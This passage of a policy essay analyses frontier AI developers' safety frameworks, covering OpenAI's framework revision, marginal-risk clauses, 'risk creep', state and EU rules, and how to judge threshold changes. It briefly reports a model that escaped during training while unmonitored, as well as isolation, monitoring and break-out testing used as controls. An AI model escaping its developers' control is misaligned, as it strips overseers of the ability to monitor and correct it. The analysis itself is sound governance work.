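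Anthropic may have had good reasons for this change. The work of an entry-level researcher is hard to define, and a company could automate much of it without any sudden acceleration. But the change removed a requirement just as a model approached it.

### OpenAI's unfinished revision

OpenAI announced its revision on 18 August 2026. Constantin called it a rewrite, while OpenAI said more cautiously that it would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

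The new text does not appear to have come out by the end of November. Version 2, from April 2025, is the latest OpenAI is known to have published, and the company was still applying its levels in the autumn. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI rated the model Critical, up from High for its predecessor.

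OpenAI had clear reasons to revise its framework. It published the first version in December 2023, well before any model came near these abilities, and the Hugging Face attack later exposed a gap in how it handled models during training. According to Constantin, OpenAI had underestimated what the model that escaped could do, and so was not monitoring it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives the fullest description of what may replace the old approach. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, when it is least sure how a model will behave. It thinks frontier training should take place without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. As a model gains wider access,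 OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

In each review, reviewers assess whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. This corrects the weakness that the Hugging Face attack revealed in thresholds based on capability alone.

The September guidelines would also require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because it doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

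The November account is less clear about who decides. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under version 2, the group oversees the whole framework and makes recommendations on safeguards. If the new text keeps the word "may", outsiders will need to know which decisions can go ahead without the group's review.

The new practices seem to have some effect on release decisions. OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it delayed to meet its safety standards. But to check the next such decision, an outsider would have to piece the standard together from a 2025 framework and a series of later posts.

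### When a rival's model changes the limit

A marginal-risk clause lets a company consider its competitors' models when choosing its own safeguards, because strict safeguards may prevent little harm if attackers can switch to another model.

The three leading developers each allow for this argument. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind can also take rivals' less protected models into account when it judges a risk.

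The clause that lets Anthropic loosen its restrictions has broadened over time. The 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version required only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under both, Anthropic started with strict future safeguards that it could lower if others did not match them, but under version 3.0 it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it is clearly ahead.

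The Frontier Model Forum calls this danger "risk creep". In a hypothetical example, the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack starts at 1%. Three companies each promise not to release a model that adds more than half a percentage point to that chance, and each measures the increase from the level of risk just before its own release.

| Step | Risk before | Risk after | Increase the company reports | Increase since the start |
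|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A drops a costly safeguard | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Company B matches A | 1.4% | 1.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Company C matches B | 1.8% | 2.2% | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |

Every company keeps its promise, yet the risk more than doubles. If they had all measured from the original 1%, B would have had to keep its safeguard. A could now start a second round by pointing to C.

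The example assumes that each release adds to the total. B's model might be cheaper than A's, be available in more countries, or give a second chance to an attacker whose account A has closed. If B's model added nothing, the total would stay at 1.4% and B's argument would be correct. In practice nobody can measure a difference of 0.4 percentage points, so a company that wants to match its rival can easily conclude that the difference is small.

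OpenAI's framework has conditions meant to prevent this. The company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its own, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The last condition is weaker than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 90%. OpenAI could go down to 91% and still be more protective, but 90 of every 1,000 dangerous requests would get through instead of 10. If the rival's model is open-weight and its users can remove every safeguard, almost any safeguards would count as more protective. The limit on how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards therefore has to come mostly from the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI attaches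 no figure to "meaningfully" in that condition.

If Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve the Risk Report. The report must assess overall risk as well as marginal risk. In the example, company C would have to publish the 2.2% as well as its own 0.4 points, which would at least make the rise visible. Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the costs are similar.

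No company's clause can stop the rise in total risk by itself, because the total depends on all the companies. They would need a common baseline, fixed at a date before the first company loosened its safeguards, and someone to add up the increases in risk from there. A company that loosened its safeguards because of a rival's release should also have to restore them if the rival later withdraws the model or makes it safer.

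### What the law adds

The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring real thresholds. For each systemic risk, a company that signs the code must define measurable risk tiers or set other criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Signing is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator can object to a tier that nobody could measure, but the company still chooses the tiers.

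California, New York and Illinois rely on publication or audit requirements. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their models, including those they use internally, and Williams and Freund note that it mandates quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish a framework. Audits are useful for checking whether a company kept its commitments, but a company with weak commitments can still pass.

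None of these laws sets a numerical limit on tolerated risk. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in OpenAI's governance framework define how large a harm must be to count, not how likely it is allowed to be.

Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also exposes those that commit to precise limits more than those that promise only "appropriate" measures, which are much harder to enforce. Companies may respond by separating their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, and OpenAI (2026) describes its governance framework as applying "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI adds that the Preparedness Framework can go beyond the law and may define catastrophic risk differently. If the legal duties apply only to the compliance document, a company could weaken its stricter voluntary policy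 without having to justify the change to a regulator.

California can also act after an incident. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A court may eventually address what a careful developer should have done, but only long after the decisions in dispute.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed shared standards. InfoCom reports that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to exceed an agreed capability limit, and that the limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grew. This would address the competition that Anthropic cited as its reason for dropping the pause, because companies would no longer fall behind by being careful. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would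 play. OpenAI also published its models' scores on perplexity, the measure it favours as a basis for the limits, but the scores come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

### Telling learning from lowering the bar

Companies will have to keep changing their thresholds, since many of the current ones are guesses. Outsiders need a way to tell whether a company changed a threshold because it learned something or because a model was about to reach it.

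Suppose a company's threshold for action is a score of 55 on a weapons test, and its new model scores 58. The company raises the threshold to 65, citing a trial in which novices gained nothing from an older model that scored 60. The trial is a good reason to raise the threshold, but it would be much more convincing if the company had announced the trial, and what result would change the threshold, before anyone knew the new model's score. The company should also have said what result would lower the threshold to 50, because if no result could have lowered it, the trial was a weak test.

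The company can also apply the old and new rules to every model it has already tested and publish which verdicts differ. Correcting a bad test should change the verdicts on several models, perhaps in both directions, so a change that affects only the newest and most valuable model is suspect.

Anthropic's timing in removing the entry-level researcher threshold was poor, because the company already knew it was hard to show that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below it. To its credit, Anthropic published its general reasons and restructured the policy before it reached the highest levels. It did not explain why it removed radiological and nuclear risks. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect these risks to cause a catastrophe, but the company should have stated its reason.

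OpenAI did better with Astra. It announced that its framework needed to change but still judged the model under the old definition of Critical. The revised framework will be a harder test. If it loosens the definition of Critical, OpenAI should say whether Astra and GPT-6 Cyber would still meet the new definition, and why.

It also helps to identify what a deleted rule did and what now serves that purpose. For example, Anthropic's Risk Reports give the public some of the information that a pause would have provided, but they don't restrain the company as a pause would have.

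Regulators could require that a looser threshold apply only to models whose training begins after the company publishes it. A company would then gain nothing by loosening a threshold for a model it had already built. The drawback is that a harmless model might be held back for months by a threshold already known to be too strict. An outside reviewer could grant exceptions, provided the company did not choose the reviewer or pay more for a favourable answer.
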